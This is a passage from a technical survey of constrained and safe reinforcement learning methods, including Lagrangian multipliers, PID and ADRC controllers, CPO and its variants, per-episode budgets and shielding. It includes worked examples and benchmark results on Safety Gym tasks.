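Stooke and colleagues reported that PID achieved the best results on Safety Gym at the time and was less sensitive to settings than the plain update. Later tests by other groups have been less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposed a different safety method and used PID as a baseline, found no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. On its version of the Car robot's Goal task, the two had the same average task score. PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but 1% of its episodes had costs above 83, compared with 64 for the plain update.

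Spoor and colleagues concluded that PID can reduce the swings but makes stability depend on well-chosen gains. It did not consistently beat the plain update in stability or return. Problems with several costs are even harder, because changing one multiplier alters the policy and therefore all the other costs. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of gains on such a task, and only a few settings, such as K_I = 0.001, held the costs fairly steady near their limits.

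### A moving target for the cost

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate controller based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique from the 1990s. The controller changes the PID rule in two ways.

First, the controller no longer compares the cost with d from the beginning. It uses a target r(t) that starts at the agent's current cost and glides down to d. If the cost starts at 65 and is not yet changing, the target is

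$$r(t) = 25 + 40\,(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-ct}$$

for a budget of 25. With c = 0.1, the target is about 54 at time 10, 33 at time 30 and 27 at time 50. The aim is to avoid a violent jump in λ while the policy is still far from safe.

Second, an *observer* estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or shifts in the policy, and the controller compensates. The final formula is a PID rule applied to the excess over r(t), plus a small correction for the curvature of the target. All three PID gains depend on the observer's gain, ω. The algorithm recalculates ω during training from recent changes in cost, to keep it above a lower limit that guarantees stability in a simplified model.

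Zhang and colleagues ran PPO with each kind of multiplier five times per task. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the budget, followed by the average cost over training. Racecar is a faster, more agile vehicle than Car.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal | 65%, 40.1 | 62%, 34.4 | 35%, 22.0 |
| Car, Button | 90%, 84.1 | 85%, 69.0 | 50%, 34.2 |
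| Car, Circle | 47%, 33.5 | 53%, 31.2 | 21%, 18.9 |
| Racecar, Push | 58%, 35.5 | 71%, 49.7 | 47%, 29.4 |

The improvement is large, although the violation rates typically varied by 15 to 20 percentage points between runs. Both changes seem to contribute. On Racecar's Goal task, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 54% with ω fixed, 65% with a constant target and 79% for PID.

However, ADRC still needs tuning. On Car's Push task, its violation rate was 16% with one gain but 86% with a gain ten times as large, which was worse than both PID (67%) and the plain multiplier (46%) in the same comparison.

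Some of the extra safety also lowers reward. On a task where a one-legged hopping robot must keep to a speed limit, ADRC combined with TRPO, an older relative of PPO, cut the violation rate from 39% to 1%. However, the average cost also halved, from 24.4 to 12.0, and the average reward fell by a quarter. The agent was more cautious, but these figures do not show whether it was any closer to the trade-off curve. On a swimming task, by contrast, TRPO had a lower average cost and 29% more reward with ADRC than with PID.

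Methods that violated the budget less often during training did not always produce better finished policies. On a running task with a speed limit, adding ADRC to RCPO cut violations during training from 18% of episodes to none. It also lowered the finished policy's cost from 15.0 to 10.2 and its reward by 29%. An older primal-dual method, PDO, violated the budget in 32% of training episodes, yet its finished policies had the highest reward in the comparison and a cost of only 5.8. Each method was run only three times, so the ranking could easily change.

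Which figures matter more depends on where the agent learns. Spoor and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods approach the cost limit over time rather than strictly enforcing it, so a designer may care more about picking the best policy from training. That is reasonable in a simulator. A smoother multiplier matters more when the agent learns on a real machine, where ADRC has yet to be tried.

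### A different price in each state

A single multiplier λ is enough for a budget on expected cost, because all states share one budget. Some designers want the stricter guarantee that the agent stays safe from every starting state, which gives each state its own constraint and multiplier. With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to compute λ(s) from the state.

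Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain why such networks are hard to train. The usual oscillation remains, and the network also spreads each mistake to similar states. Raising the penalty inside a hazard, for example, also raises it on the safe floor next to it. As the policy changes and visits different states, training may also overwrite penalties that the network had learned correctly.

Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after state s. ALaM adds a penalty that grows with the square of F(s), so that where F(s) is positive the agent pays a price of λ(s) + ρF(s) for a further increase. The second part responds to a violation immediately, before λ(s) has had time to adjust, much as the proportional term does in PID control. ALaM then calculates the value that each multiplier ought to have next,

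$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s)\big),$$

and trains the network to predict these values, as in ordinary supervised learning. Earlier methods pushed the network's parameters directly along the gradient, which can change λ(s) by the wrong amount.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost among the methods tested. A single multiplier and a conventionally trained multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. The multipliers λ(s) that ALaM learned also made physical sense. When the robot moved faster, λ(s) rose around an obstacle, because the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, because the robot would leave it sooner.

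The accompanying proof of convergence is weaker support because it assumes that expected return is a concave function of the policy, which is often untrue. In the two-junction example, expected reward was p², which is not concave.

*EigenSafe* (2025) omits the extra network. It derives a multiplier that should depend on both state and action, but its implementation uses a single number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint. This result is compatible with the objection that a single multiplier large enough for the most dangerous states makes the agent too cautious in the others.

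### One agent for many budgets

Each of these methods produces a policy for one budget, so getting another point on the trade-off curve requires training again. An alternative is to give the policy the budget as an input.

Carrara and colleagues did this in 2019, extending an earlier method for small, fully known problems. Their policy uses the state and the remaining budget to choose both an action and the budget for the next step. A car with little budget left can therefore wait behind a lorry that it would otherwise overtake. During training, the starting budget varies at random over the whole range, so the agent experiences both cautious and daring behaviour. They tested the method on a spoken dialogue system and simulated driving. They could not prove that the learning procedure converges, although it did in their experiments.

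Later work uses Transformers, the type of network behind language models, and trains them on recorded episodes. For each recorded step, the network learns to predict the action from the state, the recent history, and the total reward and total cost over the rest of the episode. A user can then request, say, a total reward of 20 at a cost of 10, and the network produces the actions that went with such totals in the data.

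*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of this approach. First, the network tries to match both the requested return and the requested cost, although the cost should be an upper limit. Second, users will typically ask for high return at low cost, which may be rare in the data. If a share α of the recorded episodes has the requested combination, the paper's bound on the gap between the requested and actual results is proportional to 1/α + 2. The bound is over 80 times as loose for a combination found in one episode in a thousand as for one found in one in ten. The paper's method, RCDT, gives more weight to recorded episodes with a good balance of return and cost, and adds a cost penalty whose weight λ adjusts automatically. It improved on earlier methods on a standard collection of recorded data, using one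 trained policy for several cost budgets.

*In-context* methods go a step further and let the agent adapt to an unfamiliar task without any change to its network. The Transformer receives the record of its own earlier episodes as input and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with a multiplier that keeps changing after training. Their method, A-Lag, starts each new task with λ = 0, raises λ after an episode that exceeds the budget and lowers it after one that stays below. The probability of each action is proportional to

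$$\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)},$$

where π(a) is the network's original probability and ĉ(a) the predicted immediate cost. If two actions are equally likely at first and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, then at λ = 1 the agent chooses the cheaper one 73% of the time.

Varied training data also helped on the two tasks of driving to a hidden goal. Agents trained on examples with many different budgets succeeded nearly twice as often as those trained with only one budget.

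The multiplier's own contribution is less clear. Compared with the same kind of Transformer without it, A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments but a lower final return in four. It did not have both fewer violations and a higher return in any environment. With a simulated four-legged robot, it exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes instead of 36%, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was the same. In that environment, A-Lag's average cost was already lower than the other Transformer's with λ held at zero, and switching the multiplier on raised it.

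## Keeping each policy update within the cost limit

A Lagrangian method increases the penalty on cost only after the policy has exceeded the cost limit. Other methods predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it, and choose the best policy that should stay within the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is the best known of these.

### How CPO chooses an update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which raises reward as far as it can while keeping the new policy close to the old one. CPO adds the budget as a second condition. If π_k is the current policy, the next policy π solves

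$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d,\\
& D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The averages run over the states that the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there, so the agent can estimate them from episodes it already has. The left side of the budget condition predicts the new policy's cost. D is the average KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ sets the size of the *trust region* within which the policy may move.

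This problem is still too hard to solve for a large network. CPO therefore treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, and D as quadratic. Let g and b be the gradients of reward and cost, e = C(π_k) − d the current excess over the budget, and H the matrix that describes the curvature of D. The change in parameters, Δθ, then solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta,$$

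and the solution has the form

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

Here λ is again the weight on cost, and κ scales the step to fit the trust region. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ slightly after each batch, while CPO recalculates it from scratch for every update.

The robot that goes fast with probability p and at medium speed otherwise has an expected cost of 2 + 8p and a budget of 5. If the trust region lets p change by at most 0.1 per update, CPO moves from p = 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.375, where the expected cost is exactly 5, and stays there. With the plain multiplier, the robot in the earlier example jumped between "always fast" and "always medium" forever.

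If the robot starts at p = 0.6, its cost is 6.8 and no permitted step brings it back within budget. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step that lowers cost:

$$\Delta\theta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Two of these *recovery steps* take p to 0.4, and an ordinary update then reaches 0.375.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian version of TRPO usually ended within the limit, but its cost jumped during training, for example when a four-legged robot first learned to run. Fixed penalties did worse. The same robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

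### Why the guarantee fails in practice

If CPO could solve its original problem exactly, the cost of the next policy would satisfy

$$C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With the typical settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400 × ε_C, or 140 if ε_C is 0.1. When each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would never exceed the cost limit, but with a discount factor near 1 it might move the policy very little at a time, so they chose larger steps and a weaker guarantee.

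Even this guarantee does not cover the algorithm that people run, for several reasons.

CPO predicts a new policy's cost using the states that the old policy visited. In the earlier example of the robot with two junctions, if turning right both times costs 100 and the robot turns right with probability 0.5 at each junction, its expected cost is 25. CPO predicts that raising the probability to 0.6 will raise the cost to 35, but the true figure is 36, because the robot now reaches the second junction more often. The bound allows for this error, but not for the further error from treating cost as linear in the parameters of a large network.

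The agent also has to estimate the cost and its gradient from a limited number of episodes. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 40, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7, which is large against a limit of 25. CPO checks each proposed step and shortens it if the predicted cost is too high, but the check relies on the same noisy data.

Finally, the bound assumes that some permitted step satisfies the budget condition. A policy that is far over budget has no such step, and the recovery steps do not guarantee how soon it will get back within budget.

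Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to account for these errors. They trained a model to predict the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, added this chance to the cost, and constrained the larger total. The margin offset most of the remaining excess cost.

### Projection, fitting and switching

Later methods kept the idea of a controlled update but simplified the calculation.

**PCPO** (projection-based constrained policy optimisation) separates reward from cost. As *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, describes it, PCPO first takes a TRPO step for reward alone and then, if the result breaks the constraint, moves it back to the nearest policy that satisfies it. In symbols,

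$$\theta' = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta' - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{e + b^{\top}(\theta'-\theta_k)}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b.$$

The numerator of the fraction is the predicted excess after the reward step. The matrix L defines what "nearest" means. Setting L to H measures distance by KL divergence, and setting it to the identity matrix measures distance by the change in parameters. From p = 0.3, the three-speed robot would first move to 0.4, where it is over budget, and then back to 0.375. PCPO has its own bound on violation, but it relies on the same linear predictions as CPO.

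**FOCOPS** (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) forgets about the network at first and asks for the best allowed probability of every action. The answer has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

The numerator contains the combined advantage that PPO-Lagrangian uses, and τ controls how far the probabilities move. If two equally likely actions have combined advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, the probability of the better action rises from 50% to 62% at τ = 2 and to 88% at τ = 0.5. FOCOPS then trains the network to approximately match these probabilities, which avoids any calculation with H. Practical versions give λ a starting value and a learning rate, as in a Lagrangian method, so λ can lag behind the policy in the same way.

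**CRPO**, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan introduced in 2021, checks the measured cost before each step instead of using a multiplier. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the agent takes a step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes a step to lower cost, much like CPO's recovery step. With steps of 0.1 and no tolerance, the three-speed robot would alternate between p = 0.3 and p = 0.4, on either side of the best mixture, and smaller steps would bring those two values closer together.

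### The 2019 Safety Gym benchmark

Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, exposed CPO's weakness in a benchmark. They trained each of five algorithms three times on each of the 18 Safety Gym tasks that contain hazards, with a cost budget of 25. The table gives the results relative to plain PPO. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the finished policy's average cost exceeds the budget.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
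|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on almost every task, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it. Ray and colleagues noted that this contradicted the 2017 result. They attributed the difference to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. They also ran CPO without its learned safety margin, which must have worsened its results. They warned that their hand-tuning might not show any method at its best.

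Lagrangian methods also work from noisy estimates, so noise alone does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that they keep raising λ while the cost is over the limit, whatever the cause. CPO relies on its own predictions of the cost, so if these are consistently too low, it can make the same mistake at every update.

The Lagrangian agents sometimes met the cost budget without learning the task. With the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian achieved none of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%. CPO achieved 55%, but it exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did.

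The figures also do not show that CPO made a worse trade-off between reward and cost. CPO's return was 0.78, whereas choosing at random between the TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian policies, in the proportion that matches CPO's excess cost, would give about 0.72. That gap means little with three runs per task, but CPO clearly failed to keep the cost within the limit the designer had set.

### Later comparisons

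*On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for the OmniSafe software library, covers 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost budget of 25 and training for 10 million steps. Six are velocity tasks, and the other eight are Goal and Button tasks with the Point and Car robots. The last two columns show averages over those eight.

| Method | Velocity tasks over budget | Goal and Button tasks over budget | Average cost | Average reward |
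|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| PCPO | 0 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 42.8 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 1 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 33.7 | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 32.6 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 28.7 | 8.0 |

Unlike in the 2019 results, CPO meets its limits on the tasks where a robot only has to control its speed, and the Lagrangian methods no longer look reliable on the others, although most of TRPO-Lagrangian's misses were small. On the Goal and Button tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO, which is stronger evidence against CPO than a missed limit. But the costs varied widely. On one Button task, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 56 with a standard deviation of 90.

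CPO did better in a newer comparison in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which used the same library and number of steps, with five runs per task. CPO's cost on Goal was just over the budget of 25, at 26.9 with the Point robot and 27.4 with Car. On Button, it was 25.0 with Point but far over budget with Car, at 33.3. Results for the same algorithm can evidently differ a good deal between studies.

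### CSPO: a quicker return to the budget

An algorithm can also respond to a violation immediately, without CPO's matrix calculations, by penalizing only the cost above the limit. P3O, a 2022 method, does this with a fixed penalty coefficient. Unlike a fixed penalty on all cost, this penalty can single out the best mixture for the three-speed robot. With a coefficient of 1, raising p increases the reward minus the penalty until the cost reaches 5, then decreases it. Any coefficient above 0.75, the optimal multiplier, gives the same mixture.

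However, the designer needs a large penalty to be sure it exceeds the optimal multiplier, and a large penalty magnifies errors in the estimated gradient. On OmniSafe's eight Goal and Button tasks, P3O always exceeded the cost budget and earned almost no reward.

CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) keeps an ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary surcharge while the policy is over budget. To size it, Belouadah and colleagues calculated the shortest step back to the limit. If the excess is e and the gradient of cost is b, that step has length e/‖b‖. A steep cost function needs only a small step, and a larger one would overshoot. CSPO aims to remove a fraction α of the excess, which gives an effective price of

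$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,e)}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

The penalty acts like the proportional term in a PID controller, except that it adjusts to the slope. It is zero when the policy is within the cost limit, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem.

CSPO returned to within the cost limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the study. On Goal with the Point robot, a violation lasted an average of 3.1 training rounds of 20,000 steps each, compared with 7.1 rounds under PPO-Lagrangian. The typical violation was about half as long as under PPO-Lagrangian. Much of this gain comes from adding any extra penalty, since APPO, an earlier method whose extra penalty does not depend on the slope, needed 4.1 rounds on the same task and recovered faster than CSPO on three of the velocity tasks.

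The finished policies improved less. On Goal with Point, CSPO had a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 23.1 at 24.3 for APPO. Faster recovery also did not always mean fewer violations. On Button with Point, CSPO averaged 104 violations and PPO-Lagrangian 83. CSPO also needs a value for α, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for velocity tasks. A rule that sets α automatically controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve reward.

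### SGPC: staying within the budget

PPO, CPO and CSPO learn from a batch of episodes and then discard it. Ray and colleagues pointed out that such agents must keep having accidents to learn about them. *Off-policy* methods store past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and learn from them many times. SAC and TD3 are common examples, and both have Lagrangian versions.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the other half of the oscillation, when a falling multiplier lets the policy drift back above the cost limit. It adds a second constraint whose multiplier does not fall.

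For each remembered state, the algorithm takes the action that the current policy would choose and asks the cost critic whether the predicted cost is above the limit. If so, it tries a few dozen small random changes to the action and selects the Δa that minimises

$$\beta\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1 + \max\big(0,\ Q_C(s,a+\Delta a) - d\big),$$

where Q_C is the critic's prediction and β is a fixed weight that favours small changes. Training then pulls the policy towards the safer action. The strength of this pull, μ, grows as long as the algorithm finds corrections and stays constant when it finds none, so it is still in place if the policy drifts out later. The corrections affect training only, and the robot always carries out the policy's own action.

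Liu and colleagues ran eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks five times each with a cost limit of 25. The table shows reward followed by cost for four of these tasks. Walker is a two-legged robot with a speed limit.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3 with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 20.6, 21.3 | 25.6, 12.6 | 23.5, 24.1 | 23.3, 9.6 |
| Car, Goal | 34.8, 25.9 | 31.8, 13.0 | 29.9, 27.3 | 29.5, 14.4 |
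| Point, Button | 32.6, 26.9 | 29.4, 14.4 | 34.7, 16.5 | 33.8, 8.8 |
| Walker | 921, 27.1 | 2,831, 1.5 | 2,680, 14.1 | 2,851, 11.7 |

Across eight tasks and two base algorithms, SGPC lowered the average cost in 15 of 16 comparisons and the reward in 10. Where both fell, the agent may have moved to a more cautious point on the trade-off curve. This is consistent with the theory, because the best policy for the original problem remains the best only if it also satisfies the added constraint. But on Goal with Point and on Walker, SAC with SGPC earned more reward at a lower cost than the ordinary Lagrangian agent, which was therefore below the curve on those tasks.

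SGPC also did far better than CPO in the same study. On Goal with the Point robot, CPO earned a reward of 7.1 in 3 million steps, against 25.6 for SAC with SGPC. Most of that gap comes from the replay buffer, since SAC with an ordinary multiplier earned 20.6. CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped, and it reached 20.5 on this task after 10 million steps in OmniSafe's results.

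## Limiting violations in every episode and during training

An agent can meet a budget on expected cost and still exceed it in single episodes, or throughout its training. To stay within a limit in every episode, the agent has to track the cost so far. Staying within it during training usually requires prior knowledge, such as a policy its designers know to be safe.

### Keeping count of the remaining budget

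Suppose a robot makes four crossings in each episode. Each time it can take a detour, which earns a reward of 1, or a shortcut through the work area, which earns 3. On the shortcut it has a 50% chance of meeting a person, which has a cost of 1. The total cost of an episode must never exceed 1.

If the robot knows only where it is and which crossing it is on, it can use the shortcut at only one of the four crossings, because two shortcuts might bring two encounters. It then earns 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. A robot that also knows how much of its budget is left can use the shortcut until it meets someone, and take the detour from then on. One episode might go like this:

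| Crossing | Budget left | Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | shortcut | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | shortcut | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | detour | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | detour | 1 | 0 |

The robot earns 8 in this episode and 7.75 on average.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, proved that this works in general when the cost of each step is 0 or 1. ("Almost sure" means with probability 1.) A policy that depends only on the current state may miss the best reward, but one that also depends on the remaining budget can reach it. They define the *minimal budget* k\*(s,a) as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within the limit:

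$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{this step may have a cost}\} + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The term in braces is 1 if a cost is possible and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the right values. Here k\* is 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. Removing every action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget leaves an ordinary MDP.

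The calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible and which may have a cost, but not how likely they are, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a certain one. If the detour also had a tiny chance of an encounter, four crossings would need a budget of 4, and no policy could guarantee a limit of 1. An agent that must learn the possible transitions from experience will find the rare ones last.

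A hard limit reduces reward more in some problems than in others. With a budget of 1 on expected cost, the crossing robot could take two shortcuts per episode and earn 8, but a quarter of its episodes would have two encounters. The hard limit lowers its average reward by only 0.25. For the robot with three speeds, a limit of 5 in every episode rules out going fast, and its reward falls from 6.25 to 4. This robot chooses only once per episode, so it cannot adjust to good or bad luck.

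### Penalising episodes that exceed the limit

An alternative that needs no list of possible transitions is to let the agent exceed the limit and penalise it for doing so. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state and change the total reward of an episode with reward R and cost C to

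$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le d,\\ R - \lambda C & \text{if } C > d.\end{cases}$$

When an episode's cumulative cost first exceeds the limit, the agent receives a penalty for all the cost so far, then a penalty of λ for each further unit. Unlike an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, which applies to all cost, this one applies only in episodes that exceed the limit.

With an infinite λ, the best policy never exceeds the limit. Jiang and colleagues also proved that a finite λ is enough to keep the *expected* cost within d. It is enough that

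$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{hard}}}{\varphi},$$

where R_free is the best reward without any limit and R_hard is the best reward with a limit on every episode. To find φ, multiply the cost of each episode within the limit by its probability, add up the results, and subtract the largest total that any policy can reach from d. For the crossing robot, the formula gives (12 − 7.75)/(1/16) = 68. That is far more than necessary. At λ = 3, a robot that has already met someone would gain 2 from another shortcut but have a 50% chance of a penalty of 6, so it would already keep to the hard limit. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a chosen λ and multiply it by 0.95 whenever no recent episode has exceeded the limit, down to a fixed minimum.

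*Saute RL* (2022) introduced the best-known method of this type. It gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. Standard algorithms such as PPO can then train the agent without a model of the environment or a safe starting policy. But the agent learns about the penalty by exceeding the limit, and a neural network trained this way may still exceed it occasionally.

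### When every step has a cost

These methods can make an agent too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, avoid unsafe regions and keep a running cost, such as energy use, as low as possible. Sauté and a method that limits the cost of the worst episodes both performed badly, and in some cases the robots hardly ever reached the goal. Methods that limited the expected cost did much better.

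Pan and colleagues explain that strict limits work well when only a few states have a cost, but not when every state does. This is plausible because a robot can keep its remaining budget by steering away from a hazard, but if every step uses energy, it runs down its budget whatever it does.

The comparison also put Sauté at a disadvantage, because the budget was the average cost that the new method had achieved. An agent can meet such a budget on average while exceeding it in half of its episodes, whereas Sauté tries to stay within it in every episode.

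Excessive caution can also occur on tasks that don't impose a cost at every step. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) tested PPO with Sauté on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found it consistently safe. It earned the highest reward of any method on the hopping robot's speed-limit task, but almost no reward on the Goal tasks under a cost limit of 5, even though a careful robot can avoid all cost on those tasks.

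### A separate controller for emergencies

If even one unsafe step is unacceptable, there is no budget to count down. The agent simply has to stay within a set of safe states. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, divide this job between two controllers. The regular controller pursues the task, and the emergency controller maximises the long-run chance of staying safe, measured by

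$$\Lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps})^{1/n}.$$

Λ is roughly the chance of surviving one more step. At Λ = 0.999, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37%, so an agent that runs indefinitely needs Λ = 1. The emergency controller chooses the action that is safest if the regular controller does the worst possible thing, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller behaving sensibly.

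Both controllers learn at the same time, but the emergency controller learns faster. The regular controller plans as if the robot will stay safe forever, so it gives more weight to next states with better survival prospects. If two next states are equally likely but one has twice the survival prospects of the other, it treats their probabilities as 2/3 and 1/3. On its own, this controller would underestimate danger. Once the emergency controller has reached Λ = 1, survival prospects are the same everywhere, and the reweighting no longer changes the probabilities.

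Lin and colleagues proved that the emergency controller converges. If some emergency policy can keep the system safe whatever the regular controller does, the final policy never leaves the safe set. The designer must specify the safe set and provide suitable emergency actions, but does not need to know the transition probabilities.

The method was tested on a 5×5 grid and on a simplified Car Goal task with a fixed layout and 169 safe states. Over 100 training runs on each, the finished policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and a good chance of reaching the goal, while two earlier methods often entered unsafe states. However, both tests included an emergency action called Shield that blocks any unsafe move, so the controller only had to learn when to use it. On the grid, Shield reduced the chance of moving in the intended direction from 70% to 60%, so using it slowed the robot.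 The Car test also did not meet one of the proof's assumptions.

The guarantee does not cover training. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions in every safe state, including the dangerous ones, and in the experiments each controller chose actions at random 10% of the time.

### Lyapunov constraints

Safe training requires a constraint that the agent can check before it acts. CPO predicts the cost of each new policy, but its bound still allows the cost to exceed the limit somewhat. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) instead turns the cost budget for a whole episode into a separate condition for each state.

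They start from a baseline policy that meets the budget and give each state s an allowance L(s) for the expected cost from there to the end of the episode. The allowance for the starting state is at most d. A new policy π is acceptable if, in every state,

$$c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s') \le L(s).$$

The cost of the current step plus the average allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Adding up these conditions over an episode shows that the episode's expected cost is at most the starting value of L, and therefore at most d. L is called a *Lyapunov function*, after a tool that control engineers use to prove that systems are stable.

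The baseline's expected future cost is a valid allowance, and adding a share of the unused budget gives the new policy more freedom. If the baseline has an expected cost of 2, the budget is 5 and each episode lasts 30 steps, the designer can add 0.1 per remaining step. From a state with an allowance of 1.8 and no immediate cost, the agent can move to a state with an allowance of 1.5. It cannot always move to one with an allowance of 2.1, but it can choose between the two with equal probability, because their average is 1.8.

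This method needs a safe baseline and either the transition probabilities or accurate estimates of future cost. It can also exclude good policies. For example, a policy that offsets a large risk in one state with lower risk elsewhere may meet the overall budget but break the condition in that state. Chow and colleagues proved that the acceptable set contains an optimal policy only if the baseline is close enough to an optimal one. In their tests on a two-dimensional planning problem, the method balanced reward and safety better than common alternatives.

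### Probabilistic shielding

A *shield* checks each action the agent chooses before the agent carries it out. Classic shields use a model of the environment to block unsafe actions entirely. ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, needs no such model. It limits expected cost, so it can sometimes allow a risky action.

The agent's state includes an allowance, which is the expected cost it may still incur. A backup critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the policy's proposal would exceed the allowance on average, the shield mixes in the action whose estimate is lowest, with just enough probability to bring the average within the allowance.

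Suppose the three-speed robot has a budget of 5 and proposes to go fast every time, at a cost of 10. The shield makes it go slowly half the time, which gives an expected reward of 5.5. If the robot then learns to propose the best mixture of fast and medium, the shield does not intervene and the expected reward rises to the optimal 6.25.

The policy's expected cost during training is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\gamma\,\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

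where x₀ is the starting allowance and Δ is the critic's largest error. At γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.1 adds almost 20 to the bound, while the experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10. Starting with a smaller allowance leaves a margin for this error but lowers the reward. The critic is also likely to be least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs protection.

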